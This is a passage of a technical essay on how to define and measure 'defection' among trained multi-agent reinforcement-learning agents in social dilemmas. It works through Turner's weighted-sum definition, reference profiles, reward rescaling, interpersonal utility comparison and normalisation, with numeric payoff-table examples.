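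Measurement error is also larger for the change in the group's total payoff than for one agent's gain. If every average payoff is accurate to within 0.2 apples, agent 1's gain can be off by 0.4, but the change in the total for two agents involves four averages and can be off by 0.8. In the running example, the true gain would lie between 0.6 and 1.4 apples and the true social loss between 1.2 and 2.8, so the error could not change the classification. With ten agents, the change in the total could be off by as much as 4 apples. A policy that slightly harms many agents is therefore harder to classify than one that greatly harms a single rival.

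Leibo and colleagues' four inequalities already contain much of what Turner's method requires. If mutual cooperation is the reference profile, a player who deviates gains personally when T > R, which they call greed, and causes a social loss when 2R > T + S. A payoff table that meets their conditions therefore contains a formal defection from mutual cooperation if it shows greed, but not if it shows only fear, as in a Stag Hunt. A wolf that hunts alone when its partner would certainly have joined it also lowers its own payoff, so it counts as a defector only relative to a profile in which the partner is unreliable.

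Turner acknowledged that his proposal "would still have a free parameter", the reference profile. This choice can greatly change which agents count as defectors. Suppose agent 1 fires at its rival and agent 2 fires back. Relative to peace, both have defected. If the researcher takes agent 1's aggression as given, only agent 2's response can count as a defection. If mutual aggression is the reference and also an equilibrium, neither agent can defect. Independent learners tend to settle near an equilibrium if they settle at all, so a researcher who used their final policies as the reference would find little or no defection, even in a group that had ruined its harvest.

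The choice is just as important when cooperation comes in degrees. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* includes a public goods game in which each player has $1 and may contribute any part of it. A fund multiplies each player's contribution and divides the result equally among all players. Contributions up to a threshold earn a higher multiple than those above it. Suppose there are four players, the threshold is 50 cents, and the multiples are 3 and 2. A player who contributes 50 cents can then be a defector or a benefactor:

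| What the other three contribute, and what the player contributed before | Change in the player's payoff | Change in the total | Verdict on contributing 50 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 each | +$0.25 | −$0.50 | defection |
| nothing | −$0.125 | +$1.00 | a sacrifice for the group |

Defection in Turner's sense is therefore a property of a change from one policy to another, and a policy on its own is neither cooperative nor defecting.

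One might try to avoid an arbitrary choice of reference by using the profile with the highest total payoff. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* takes a similar approach when it measures cooperation against agents trained to maximise the total. No switch from this profile can raise the total, so requiring a social loss excludes only switches that leave the total exactly the same. Whether an agent counts as a defector therefore depends almost entirely on whether it gains by switching.

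The highest total can also require some agents to do badly. In the simplified Cleanup game with five agents, each cleaner adds 1 apple to everybody's harvest and gives up 2 of its own. If only the first two cleaners add any apples, the best total is 11, with two cleaners who earn 1 each and three pickers who earn 3 each. A cleaner that stops cleaning earns 2 and lowers the total to 8. By Turner's definition it defects, although it was earning a third of what the pickers earned and still earns less than they did. The pickers cannot defect, since none of them would gain by cleaning. Someone who thinks the cleaners should get turns at picking would have to make rotation the reference profile.

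### Breaking an agreement

A commenter on Turner's post proposed a simpler definition, in which a player or a subgroup of a coalition defects when it benefits from violating the strategy the coalition expects. This is closer to the everyday meaning of defection, which involves abandoning a duty or allegiance. The definition doesn't require adding up payoffs, and it can treat several players who break away together as a single defector, whereas Turner's considers one player at a time.

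Turner's definition can miss defection when agents divide a fixed total. If two gatherers agree to split ten apples evenly and one takes six, most people would say that it has defected. Under Turner's definition with equal weights, it has not, because the total is still ten. Unequal weights cannot solve the problem. If agent 2's payoff has the greater weight, taking an extra apple counts as defection for agent 1 but not for agent 2.

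Turner replied with a case in which the agreement itself is bad. Suppose the expected strategy is that nobody receives any of a resource, and one player proposes to divide it equally. Everyone would be better off, so it seems odd to call the proposal a defection. The reader accepted that it would count as one, and answered that a coalition can agree in advance to permit changes that benefit everybody. If it hasn't, breaking the agreement is still a violation.

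The reader later suggested using separate terms for violating a coalition's agreement and for harming the coalition. That seems right, since either can happen without the other. For the agents in this report, harm is easier to establish than violation. Independent learners in the apple game have made no agreement, so a researcher would have to invent one, with as much freedom as in choosing a reference profile.

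### Deliberately wasting value

Another reader objected to adding up payoffs at all. If someone takes some of an absent neighbour's milk and leaves potatoes in return, there may be no way to say, without a market price, how many potatoes make this a fair trade and not a theft. The reader therefore suggested reserving "defection" for deliberately choosing a Pareto-inferior outcome, meaning one where another available outcome would be better for at least one player and worse for none. This test requires only each player's own ranking of the outcomes.

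It also distinguishes waste from hard bargaining. The reader pointed to an experiment in which two people, AA and JW, played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with unequal payoffs. AA thought he should be able to defect occasionally to even out their earnings. JW thought both should always cooperate, and defected to get AA to cooperate again. In the reader's view, the two disagreed about how to share the gains from cooperation, and AA was not trying to exploit JW. An explanation might have spared them several rounds of punishment.

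Turner answered that the proposal gives the wrong result in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Turner had no interest in a definition that doesn't count defecting in that game as defection. In the running example, mutual cooperation gives payoffs of 3 and 3, and a lone defection gives 4 to the defector and 0 to the cooperator. No other outcome gives the defector as much as 4, so the lone defection is not Pareto-inferior to any of them. Mutual defection gives 1 and 1, so it is Pareto-inferior to mutual cooperation. The proposal would therefore count retaliating against a defector as defection, but not exploiting a cooperative partner.

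The reader's main point still holds despite this reply, because summing payoffs requires some way of comparing them, and Turner agreed that this is a strong assumption. But the Pareto test checks something different, which is whether players are wasting value they could have shared. It also depends on what a player believes its options are and whether it chose the worse one on purpose. Neither is easy to establish for a neural network that learned by trial and error.

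### Defection as a type of behaviour

Most research on trained agents still uses a behavioural label for defection. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) follows Leibo and colleagues in describing cooperation and defection in sequential social dilemmas as "policies or behavioral patterns". *Fairness over Equality* (2026) uses two sets of policies that "are said to implement" cooperation and defection, but does not specify how a policy is assigned to either set.

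The best argument for the label is that agents need it during play. To reciprocate cooperation, an agent has to recognise whether its partner is cooperating, and it usually sees only the partner's behaviour. It cannot replay the episode with a different policy to see how the total would change, and it may not know the partner's rewards. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* cites 2018 work by Lerer and Peysakhovich, whose agents learn a cooperative and a defecting policy and switch between them in response to the other agent. Such a strategy needs a signal that is available immediately, even if it is sometimes wrong.

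This advantage disappears for a researcher who analyses the agents afterwards. Turner regarded the label as a "qualitative metric" and preferred to measure payoffs. Harvest supports his view, because firing the beam there can help the group.

A researcher can also base the label on payoffs without adding different players' rewards together. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025) extends a framework by Peña and Nöldeke in which two actions form a cooperate-defect pair if R > P, R ≥ S and T ≥ P, with at least one of the last two inequalities strict. Mutual cooperation is then better for a player than mutual defection, and a player is never worse off when the other cooperates. Each inequality compares two payoffs of the same player, so multiplying that player's rewards by five would not change whether it holds.

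The drawback is that an action can count as "defect" when nobody gains from it. The pooled version of the running example has R = 6, S = T = 4 and P = 2, so it passes all three tests, although each agent loses 2 by defecting. The paper therefore calls a game a cooperative dilemma only if cooperation is also part of a profile with the highest average payoff and defection is part of an equilibrium with a lower average payoff. The pooled game does not qualify, because its only equilibrium is mutual cooperation. The Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 8 shows the opposite disagreement with Turner. Leaving mutual cooperation there still counts as playing "defect" under Peña and Nöldeke's definition, because it hurts the partner, but it is not a defection under Turner's, because the defector gains more than the partner loses.

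## Why identical reward functions make defection comparable

Turner decides whether an agent has defected by comparing its gain with the others' losses, which requires weights for how much each agent's payoff counts. A reader of *What counts as defection?* objected that there is no general way to weigh one person's utility against another's. Turner replied that he was not trying to solve that problem. He takes the weights as given and asks which actions are defections under them. For empirical analysis of trained agents, he supposed that one would want to ensure, for example, that the reward functions are identical.

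The reader considered this a serious limitation. If players may choose the weights, any of them can insist that its own gains matter more, and the definition no longer rules anything out. Turner answered that he wanted to describe behaviour, not prescribe it. That is a fair defence of a mathematical definition, but it helps less when a researcher reports that a trained agent defected, because that finding depends on weights somebody chose.

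Turner never spelled out the reasoning behind his remark about reward functions. It probably runs as follows.

1. Whether an action is a defection depends on a weighted sum of different agents' payoffs.
2. Multiplying all of one agent's rewards by a positive number leaves its preferences, and every equilibrium of the game, unchanged.
3. The same multiplication affects the sum exactly as a change in that agent's weight would, and it can reverse the verdict.
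4. The agents' preferences and the game's equilibria therefore cannot settle whether an action is a defection. Something else has to fix the relative size of the agents' rewards.
5. Giving all agents the same reward function does this, because nobody can then rescale one agent's rewards without making the functions differ.

Everything up to the fourth step is arithmetic. The last step is less certain, because agents can share a unit of measurement without deserving equal weight.

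### Rescaling one agent's rewards

Suppose the designer of the running example (R = 3, S = 0, T = 4, P = 1) pays agent 1 five points per apple and agent 2 one point. Agent 1's payoffs become R = 15, S = 0, T = 20 and P = 5. It still earns more by defecting whatever agent 2 does, and mutual defection is still the only equilibrium. But the total payoff is now 18 at mutual cooperation and 20 when agent 1 alone defects, so agent 1 has caused no social loss, although it took the same apples as before. If agent 2 makes the same move instead, the total falls from 18 to 4, so agent 2 has defected.

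With general weights α₁ and α₂ and one point per apple, agent 1's departure from mutual cooperation changes the weighted sum by

α₁ × 1 − α₂ × 3.

This is negative only while agent 1's weight is less than 3 times agent 2's. Paying agent 1 more per apple has the same effect as raising its weight:

| Points per apple (agent 1, agent 2) | Change in total if agent 1 leaves mutual cooperation | Change in total if agent 2 leaves mutual cooperation |
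|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | −2 | −2 |
| 2, 1 | −1 | −5 |
| 3, 1 | 0 | −8 |
| 5, 1 | +2 | −14 |

Both agents gain by leaving in every row, so each move is a defection wherever the change in the total is negative. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026), which concerns an AI agent acting for several parties, treats the equivalence of scale and weight as an advantage, because a plain sum can represent any weighted sum if the weights are built into the rewards. The equivalence also means that every plain sum has implicit weights. The "unweighted sum" of rewards in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* treats the players equally only if a point is worth the same to each.

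Rescaling can change which outcome looks best for the group. Measured in apples, the highest total is 6, at mutual cooperation. If agent 1 gets five points per apple, the highest total is 20, which occurs when agent 1 exploits agent 2. The price of anarchy, a common measure of how much a group loses through selfish play, is the best total divided by the total at the worst equilibrium. It rises from 6/2 = 3 to 20/6 ≈ 3.3. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) gives a similar example and explains that adding payoffs assumes a common unit, which standard game-theoretic models do not supply.

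Those models usually measure payoffs by von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, which represents how a player ranks gambles. Its zero and unit are arbitrary. Huttegger, Rubin and Zollman (2019), in *Invariance and Symmetry in Evolutionary Dynamics*, count a claim as meaningful only if it stays true on every equally valid scale. For example, a day of 30 degrees Fahrenheit is not "twice as hot" as one of 15, because the same days measure about −1 and −9 in Celsius. Claims about Nash equilibria pass this test, but claims about defection fail it unless something ties the agents' scales together. Without that, adding the agents' payoffs is like adding temperature changes measured in different units. If one room warms by 10 degrees Celsius and another cools by 15 degrees Fahrenheit, adding the readings gives −5. The first room warmed by 18 degrees Fahrenheit, so the correct sum is +3 degrees Fahrenheit.

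This comparison requires the agents' rewards to share a unit, but not a zero point. If agent 2 received 100 extra points in every episode, the total would rise by 100 both before and after each switch, so the same switches would count as defection. To identify defection, a researcher must therefore be able to compare gains and losses between agents, but need not know which agent is better off overall. Some other standards of welfare, such as the payoff of the worst-off agent, would also require knowing who is better off.

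Extra points that depend only on the other agent's behaviour don't change an agent's incentives, because the agent cannot influence them, but they can change how defection affects the total reward. Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, proves that among transformations applied to each player's payoffs separately, only positive affine ones are guaranteed to preserve all equilibria. These multiply a player's payoffs by a positive number and add an amount that may depend on the other players' actions but not on the player's own. For example, if agent 2 receives 5 extra points whenever agent 1 defects, agent 2's incentives stay the same, but agent 1's departure from mutual cooperation now raises the total from 6 to 9.

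An observer therefore could not tell from the agents' choices whether they defect, even if the observer knew the value of a point. This is an obstacle in studies of human subjects. Researchers who train agents can read the reward functions in the code, but they still have to justify adding them together.

### Any harmful gain can count as a defection

The threshold of 3 is specific to the running example, but every action that raises the mover's payoff and lowers at least one other agent's has a threshold of this kind. Such an action is a defection under some weightings and not under others.

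To prove this, let the mover gain g and let one other agent lose h, where both numbers are positive. Call their weights α and β, and give everyone else a weight of zero. The weighted sum then changes by

αg − βh.

It falls if α/β is less than h/g and rises if α/β is greater. Since the weights may be any non-negative numbers, either result is possible. Giving the remaining agents small enough positive weights, instead of excluding them, does not change the sign of the result.

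Whatever the weights, an action is never a defection if it doesn't benefit the agent taking it or if it harms no one. Each agent's own ranking of the outcomes is enough to identify both cases, so Turner's definition still has some use when rewards can't be compared. But it doesn't settle the case people usually argue about, in which one agent gains and another loses.

The ratio h/g also determines how precisely a researcher must compare rewards. Suppose the researcher knows only that a point to agent 1 is worth between half and twice as much as a point to agent 2. In the running example, agent 1's departure from mutual cooperation is a defection throughout that range, because the largest possible weight ratio, 2, is below the threshold of 3. If agent 1 had instead gained 2 apples while its partner lost 3, the threshold would be 1.5, and the researcher could not tell whether the departure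 was a defection.

When several agents lose and all have the same weight, h is their combined loss. In the simplified Cleanup game, a cleaner that stops cleaning gains 1 apple, and each of the four others loses 1. The cleaner defects unless its weight is at least 4 times each of theirs. The threshold can also be below 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 8, a lone defector gains 5 and its partner loses 3, so the move is a defection only if the mover's weight is less than 0.6 times the partner's. The move is not a defection if the weights are equal, but it is if the partner has twice the mover's weight. If researchers report the threshold along with the verdict, readers can apply their own weights.

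### Why symmetry calls for equal weights

Besides providing a common unit, identical reward functions can make the game symmetric, as long as the agents also have the same abilities, discount factors and chances of starting in each place. In a symmetric game, swapping the names "agent 1" and "agent 2" changes nothing else. It seems reasonable to require that the swap also not change whether an action counts as defection. If agent 1 defects by leaving mutual cooperation, then agent 2 should also count as a defector when it does the same.

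Only equal weights always satisfy this requirement. Suppose two gatherers divide a basket of ten apples, and agent 1's weight, α₁, is greater than agent 2's, α₂. If agent 1 takes one more apple, it gains 1 and agent 2 loses 1, so the weighted sum changes by α₁ − α₂. This is positive, so agent 1 has not defected. If agent 2 takes one more instead, the sum changes by α₂ − α₁, which is negative, so agent 2 has defected. The two actions differ only in which agent performed them. The same argument applies if agent 2's weight is greater, and to each pair of agents in a larger symmetric group.

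A single game may not require the weights to be equal. In the running example, weights of 2 and 1 pass the test, because each agent defects by leaving mutual cooperation whenever the ratio of the weights is between 1/3 and 3. The weights must be equal only if a researcher uses the same ones for all symmetric games, including those in which the mover's gain is close to the other agent's loss.

The requirement also has no effect unless the game is symmetric. If agent 1 earns five points per apple and agent 2 earns one, swapping the agents' names produces a different game. One researcher could then weight the agents' points equally, another could weight their apples equally, and both could say that they treated the agents equally.

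Even in a symmetric game, the requirement assumes that nothing outside the game is relevant. If agent 1 gathered food for a hospital and agent 2 for a luxury restaurant, some people would give agent 1's apples more weight, although both agents receive one point per apple. They could do so without making a mathematical error, because their objection would be that the reward functions leave out something important.

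Two situations need no weights. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that with only one agent, maximising the group's welfare means maximising that agent's payoff, so single-agent reinforcement learning avoids the ethical questions that arise with several agents. The same is true in a common-payoff game, which also leaves no opportunity for defection. Researchers can then state a clear objective, and the remaining difficulty is getting the agents to settle on the same best outcome.

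### When the same formula is not enough

If both agents receive one point per apple, a point stands for the same thing in each payoff, but it may not matter equally to both agents. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026) discusses this problem for households that generate electricity and sometimes have to reduce what they feed into the grid. A kilowatt-hour is the same amount of energy everywhere, but according to the paper, it is hard to justify treating a unit of utility as equally significant for all households without first finding out in detail what energy is worth to each of them. A family that depends on the income would lose more from the same reduction than one that hardly notices it.

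For gatherers trained from scratch, there may be no fact about how much apples matter to each agent beyond the reward function. Their need for apples exists only in that function, and Turner's definition does not require points to matter to them in any other way. Comparing their points then depends on whether the person judging them has a reason to count the points equally. If the agents act for people, as trading or negotiating programs do, the same gain in money may matter much more to one client than to the other, so the problem of comparing their gains returns.

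Different discount factors can also undermine the comparison. Suppose agent 1 has γ = 0.99, agent 2 has γ = 0.9, and a change of policy gives agent 1 one more apple and agent 2 three fewer. If this happens ten steps from now, agent 1's payoff rises by 0.90 and agent 2's falls by 1.05, so the total falls and the change is a defection. If it happens twenty steps from now, agent 1 gains 0.82 and agent 2 loses only 0.36, so the total rises and the change is no longer a defection. The reward functions and the number of apples are the same in both cases. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* defines welfare as a sum of payoffs that each party discounts at its own rate. Over long periods, such a sum gives almost no weight to the losses of impatient parties. A researcher who considers this unfair can judge the agents by applying one discount factor to all their rewards, even if they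 trained with different ones.

It also matters whether the payoffs are resources, such as apples, or utilities. In game theory, a utility covers everything a player cares about, including any concern for others or dislike of breaking a promise. Another reader of Turner's post pointed out that such feelings should already be part of the payoffs. The distinction makes no difference in the apple game, because an agent's reward function counts only its own apples. If both agents instead trained on their own apples plus half of the other's, mutual cooperation would give each of them 3 + 1.5 = 4.5, and defecting against a cooperator would give 4 + 0 = 4. The defecting agent would gain an apple but lose half a point of reward, so the move counts as defection only if the payoffs are measured in apples rather than in the rewards the agents trained on.

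If only one agent is rewarded for the other's apples, the sum of their rewards can rise while the total harvest falls. Suppose agent 1 trains on its own apples plus half of agent 2's, while agent 2 trains only on its own. Agent 2 then changes its policy and gains five apples, while agent 1 loses six. The harvest falls by 1, but agent 1's reward falls by only 3.5 because it includes 2.5 points for agent 2's gain. Agent 2's reward rises by 5, so the sum rises by 1.5. By this measure agent 2 has not defected, but only because the sum counts each of agent 2's apples one and a half times and each of agent 1's apples once.

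Identical reward functions avoid this distortion. If each agent's reward includes half of the other's apples, every apple adds 1.5 to the total reward, so the total is always proportional to the harvest. In the same example, the total reward falls by 1.5 while agent 2's own reward rises by 2, so agent 2 has defected whether the collective outcome is measured in reward or in apples.

Using a resource is the easiest way to make payoffs comparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives money, slices of cake and land as suitable measures of success in models of cultural evolution. People always want more of them, and one person's amount can be meaningfully compared with another's. Apples belong on this list. But as the article also notes, using only such quantities would severely limit the problems one could study. Agents that do different jobs may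 have no resource in common.

### Robbins and Harsanyi on comparing persons

Economists were already debating such comparisons in the 1930s, when Lionel Robbins argued that no observation can show that one person gets more satisfaction from something than another does, so whoever compares them makes a value judgement. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1938, reprinted in 1997), he explained how he had come to this view. He recalled a story about a high-caste Brahmin who rejected counting everyone's happiness equally because he considered himself ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin but could not see how to prove him wrong. In the running example, a weight of ten would similarly favour a gatherer, who could leave mutual cooperation without defecting, since 10 is well above 3.

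Economists have often cited Robbins to show that comparisons of utility between people are meaningless. Mises Wire, a site that promotes the Austrian school of economics, disputes this reading of his 1938 article, even though it publishes arguments against such comparisons. Robbins himself called the practical consequences of his disagreement with economists who made them "very slender". If Mises Wire's reading is right, a researcher may give the agents equal weights but should present the weights as an assumption, not a finding.

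In 1955, John Harsanyi proved that if individuals and society all rank gambles consistently, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Turner mentions this theorem when he introduces his weights. The theorem supports using a sum but doesn't determine the weights. Multiplying one person's utilities by five and dividing that person's weight by five leaves the ranking unchanged.

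Harsanyi used a separate argument to choose the weights. He thought that people can judge what it would be like to be somebody else, with that person's circumstances and tastes. If two people are alike in everything one can observe, he saw no good reason to suppose that one gets more satisfaction than the other. This argument fits trained agents better than people. Nobody can inspect the inner capacity that the Brahmin could appeal to, but a researcher can check whether two gatherers run the same learning program with the same reward function.

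Harsanyi also asked which outcome a person would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone in the group. When agents have identical reward functions, this thought experiment makes comparisons between them unnecessary. Suppose a gatherer is equally likely to take either place in the running example. If the agents in both places cooperate, the gatherer expects 3 apples. If one of them defects, the gatherer expects the average of 4 and 0, which is 2. So when the equally weighted sum falls, the gatherer can expect less. It only has to compare its own prospects under its own reward function. If the two agents had different reward functions, it would also have to compare a point under one function with a point under the other, which is the original problem.

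### Fitness as a common scale

John Maynard Smith, who introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy, found it paradoxical that game theory applies more readily to biology than to economic behaviour, for which it was designed (preface to his 1982 book, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Part of his explanation was that game theory requires very different outcomes to be measured on a single scale. For people that scale is utility, which he regarded as somewhat artificial, but biologists can use Darwinian fitness, which is a natural scale because a meal, a wound and a lost territory all affect how many offspring an animal can expect to leave.

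Maynard Smith compared different outcomes for the same animal, but counting offspring also lets us compare animals with one another. Each additional chick that survives adds one bird to the next generation, whichever parents raised it. Huttegger and colleagues describe such counts as an absolute scale, which means that there is no choice of unit, so we can't count one bird's chicks five times. Natural selection in effect adds up the offspring of all carriers of a trait, so a biologist who does the same is describing a process that takes place anyway.

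Even in biology, the number of offspring is a crude measure of how much a trait contributes to an animal's success, according to Huttegger and colleagues. They also warn that when two populations evolve in response to each other, rescaling one population's payoffs can change which final state they reach, as it did for the two learners in Chicken. A model of two such populations therefore has to tie their fitness scales together. This may be acceptable for two groups within a species, but Huttegger and colleagues doubt that it is appropriate for two different species. A similar doubt applies to comparing gatherers with agents that have a quite different task.

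Reward acts as fitness when a training program copies the agents that score highest. Independent learners never reproduce or imitate one another, so no process adds up their rewards, and the researcher has to choose the weights and do the sum. Selection can provide a common unit, but it doesn't determine what is good for the group. A biologist who calls an animal a defector because others lose more offspring than it gains has still decided that everyone's offspring should count equally.

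### Whether the reward functions must be identical

A researcher doesn't need identical reward functions if there is a justified way to weight the agents' rewards. If agent 1 earns five points per apple and agent 2 earns one, weights of 1/5 and 1 make the weighted total equal the number of apples, and the same actions count as defection as in the original game. Turner suggests that weights might reflect a social agreement or the result of bargaining. Market prices, where they exist, could also provide the weights. A rough estimate is often enough, as long as all plausible weights give the same answer about whether an action is defection.

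One can also avoid weighing one agent's units against another's by multiplying payoffs instead of adding them. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* cites a classical result, due to Amartya Sen and others, on ranking outcomes when gains are not comparable between agents. The only continuous rules that meet a few mild conditions for all possible payoffs are those that let a single agent's payoff decide everything. But according to *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, another rule works if every agent's payoff stays above some baseline. It ranks outcomes by the product of the agents' surpluses over their baselines, possibly with a different exponent for each agent. Multiplying agent 1's surplus by five in every outcome then multiplies every product by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

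Using the product means the researcher no longer has to say what a point is worth to each agent, but does have to choose the baseline from which to measure each agent's gains. Suppose the baseline in the running example is one apple below zero, so that each surplus is the harvest plus 1. The product is 4 × 4 = 16 when both agents cooperate, 5 × 1 = 5 when one defects, and 2 × 2 = 4 when both do. Exploiting a cooperator lowers the product, and so does retaliating against a defector. If the baseline is only a tenth of an apple below zero, the products are 9.61, 0.41 and 1.21. Exploitation still lowers the product, but retaliation now raises it and so no longer counts as a defection.

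Identical reward functions are also not sufficient. They guarantee that payoffs use the same unit only if the agents also discount future rewards in the same way, and they do not show that a gain to one agent matters as much as the same gain to another. Equal weights follow only if we also require the verdict to stay the same when the agents' names are swapped, and this requirement applies only when the whole game is symmetric. Turner's suggestion is therefore best understood as a convenient way to set up an experiment. Anyone who prefers unequal weights in a symmetric game has to justify them by a difference between the agents that is not part of the game. If the reward functions differ, even a researcher who favours equal weights must first specify a common unit for the payoffs.

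## When reward functions differ in scale or by role

Suppose agent 1 keeps the payoffs of the running example (R = 3, S = 0, T = 4, P = 1), while agent 2 trains on a different reward function and has R = 6, S = 0, T = 10 and P = 1. Each letter now needs a subscript to show whose payoff it is, and the table holds eight separate numbers:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 3, 6 | 0, 10 |
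| **Agent 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each agent's own payoffs still form a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both agents have T > R > P > S, so each does better by defecting whatever the other does, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

Rescaling payoffs can change whether a move lowers the group total, and so whether it counts as a defection. The total is 9 at mutual cooperation, 10 when agent 2 defects alone, 4 when agent 1 defects alone, and 2 at mutual defection. If agent 2 leaves mutual cooperation, it gains 4 and agent 1 loses 3. The total rises by 1, so with equal weights this is not a defection in Turner's sense. But agent 2's payoffs span 10 points and agent 1's only 4. If a researcher first divides each agent's payoffs by their range, agent 2 gains 0.4 and agent 1 loses 0.75. The total then falls by 0.35, so the same move is a defection.

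### Two readings of 2R > T + S

The third condition for a social dilemma also splits in two. Applied to a single agent, it becomes 2Rᵢ > Tᵢ + Sᵢ, which means that agent i would rather cooperate in every round than take turns at exploiting and being exploited. This holds for both agents here, since 6 > 4 and 12 > 10. Applied to the group, it becomes a pair of inequalities:

R₁ + R₂ > T₁ + S₂ and R₁ + R₂ > S₁ + T₂.

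The left inequality holds (9 > 4) and the right one fails (9 < 10). In a symmetric game, all of these inequalities are the same.

The opposite mismatch is possible too. Let agent 1 have R = 8, S = 0, T = 9 and agent 2 have R = 3, S = 0, T = 7, with P = 1 for both. Mutual cooperation gives the highest total, 11, but agent 2 would earn 3.5 per round instead of 3 if the agents took turns defecting.

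Still, the individual reading does reveal something about the group. Suppose it holds for both agents. Multiplying each agent's inequality by its weight and adding the results gives

2(α₁R₁ + α₂R₂) > (α₁T₁ + α₂S₂) + (α₁S₁ + α₂T₂).

The right-hand side adds the weighted total when agent 1 defects alone to the weighted total when agent 2 does. On average, then, a lone defection yields less than mutual cooperation, so at least one of the two must yield less. If both agents also gain by leaving (T > R), at least one of them defects by doing so, whatever the weights. Rescaling can change which agent counts as the defector, but it cannot clear both. In the example, everything depends on how much a point to agent 2 counts relative to a point to agent 1:

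| Weight of agent 2's points relative to agent 1's | Agent 1 leaves mutual cooperation | Agent 2 leaves mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| below 1/6 | not a defection | defection |
| between 1/6 and 3/4 | defection | defection |
| above 3/4 | defection | not a defection |

Adding the raw points gives a relative weight of 1, and dividing by the ranges gives 4/10, which falls in the middle row.

### Which conclusions survive rescaling

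A conclusion still holds when reward functions differ in scale if it compares each agent's payoffs only with that agent's other payoffs. Multiplying all of an agent's payoffs by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to them, does not change which side of the comparison is larger.

| Survives separate rescaling | Depends on the agents' relative scales |
|---|---|
| Best responses and Nash equilibria | The group's total or average payoff |
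| R > P, greed and fear, checked agent by agent | Which outcome has the highest total |
| 2R > T + S as one agent's preference | 2R > T + S as a comparison of group totals |
| Whether one outcome is a Pareto improvement on another | The price of anarchy |
| Whether an action benefits one agent and harms another | Whether that action is a formal defection under fixed weights |
| How likely a partner must be to cooperate before an agent prefers to defect | How likely the partner must be to cooperate before defecting lowers the total |

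The left column describes only the game. Rescaling a Q-learner's rewards leaves the game's equilibria unchanged but can still change the learner's behavior if its temperature is fixed.

Researchers need both columns even when the unit is clear, for example when agents have unequal endowments. Suppose agent 1 starts with 10 apples and agent 2 starts with 2. Each agent either keeps its apples or puts them all into a pot, which grows by half and is then divided equally.

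| | Agent 2 contributes | Agent 2 keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 contributes** | 9, 9 | 7.5, 9.5 |
| **Agent 1 keeps** | 11.5, 1.5 | 10, 2 |

Payoffs are in apples, both agents are subject to the same rule, and the total is highest when both contribute. If agent 1 switches to keeping its apples, it gains 2.5 and agent 2 loses 7.5, so this is a defection when the two agents' payoffs are weighted equally. But agent 1 gets R = 9 from mutual cooperation, which is fewer apples than it started with, and P = 10 from mutual defection, so the situation is not a social dilemma for agent 1. A researcher who reported only the defection would leave out that agent 1 had no reason to want the arrangement.

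### Choosing weights openly or by bargaining

The most direct way to handle differing scales is to state the weights and justify them. In the eight-number example, a researcher who can argue that agent 2's points are worth between a fifth and a half of agent 1's can call both departures defections without settling on an exact weight. However, readers who reject the argument for the weights will also reject that classification.

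Weights can also come from a bargaining rule. John Nash's rule picks the outcome with the largest product of the agents' gains over what each would get without an agreement. If no agreement means mutual defection, mutual cooperation gives gains of 2 and 5, and no other outcome or mixture of outcomes has a larger product. Mutual cooperation also maximises a weighted sum in which each agent's weight is 1 divided by its gain, or 1/2 and 1/5. Under these weights, both departures are defections. Multiplying agent 2's rewards by five would multiply its gain by five and divide its weight by five, so both would still be defections.

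The bargain depends heavily on the fallback, though. Suppose agent 2 could count on 5 points without any agreement, while agent 1 could still count on only 1. Nash's rule would then have the agents cooperate most of the time but let agent 2 defect alone in 5 rounds out of 24. Under the weights that go with this bargain, each of agent 2's points counts for exactly 3/4 of one of agent 1's, and at that ratio agent 2's defecting alone no longer lowers the weighted total. The rule therefore allows an agent with a strong fallback to exploit its partner to some extent, which is realistic as a description of bargaining but odd as a standard for judging defection.

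Bargaining also requires the parties to know what the outcomes are worth. In *Some Experimental Games*, Flood (1958) applied a bargaining principle to situations such as the sale of a used car and found the results satisfactory. But his bargainers sometimes did poorly when the payoff was hard to judge. An independent learner is in a worse position because it never learns the other agent's payoffs.

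### Normalising each agent's payoffs

Normalisation uses a formula, rather than a researcher's judgement, to set the weights. To normalise by range, a researcher subtracts an agent's lowest payoff from all its payoffs, then divides the results by the difference between its highest and lowest payoffs. In a Prisoner's Dilemma the lowest payoff is S and the highest is T, so after normalisation every agent has S = 0 and T = 1. In the example, R becomes 0.75 for agent 1 and 0.6 for agent 2.

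After normalisation, a lone defection always gives a total of 1, whichever agent commits it. Leaving mutual cooperation is therefore a defection for both agents if their normalised R values add to more than 1, and for neither otherwise. Here they add to 1.35, so the total falls by 0.35 in both cases. If each agent satisfies 2R > T + S, each normalised R exceeds 1/2, and leaving mutual cooperation must be a defection for both. Both agents get the same verdict because of the method, so the match is not a finding about them. If the points are apples for both agents, agent 2 adds an apple to the harvest by exploiting agent 1, and normalising hides this.

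To normalise by variance, the researcher subtracts the agent's average payoff and divides by the standard deviation. If the four outcomes are weighted equally, the standard deviations are about 1.58 and 4.02. Agent 2's departure then changes the total by 0.99 − 1.90, or about −0.90, which gives the same verdict as normalising by range. Variance uses every cell of the table, while the range uses only the two extremes, so one badly measured payoff usually distorts the variance less. But the researcher has to choose how to weight the outcomes. Weighting them by how often they occur fails when both agents always defect, because only one outcome occurs and the standard deviation is zero.

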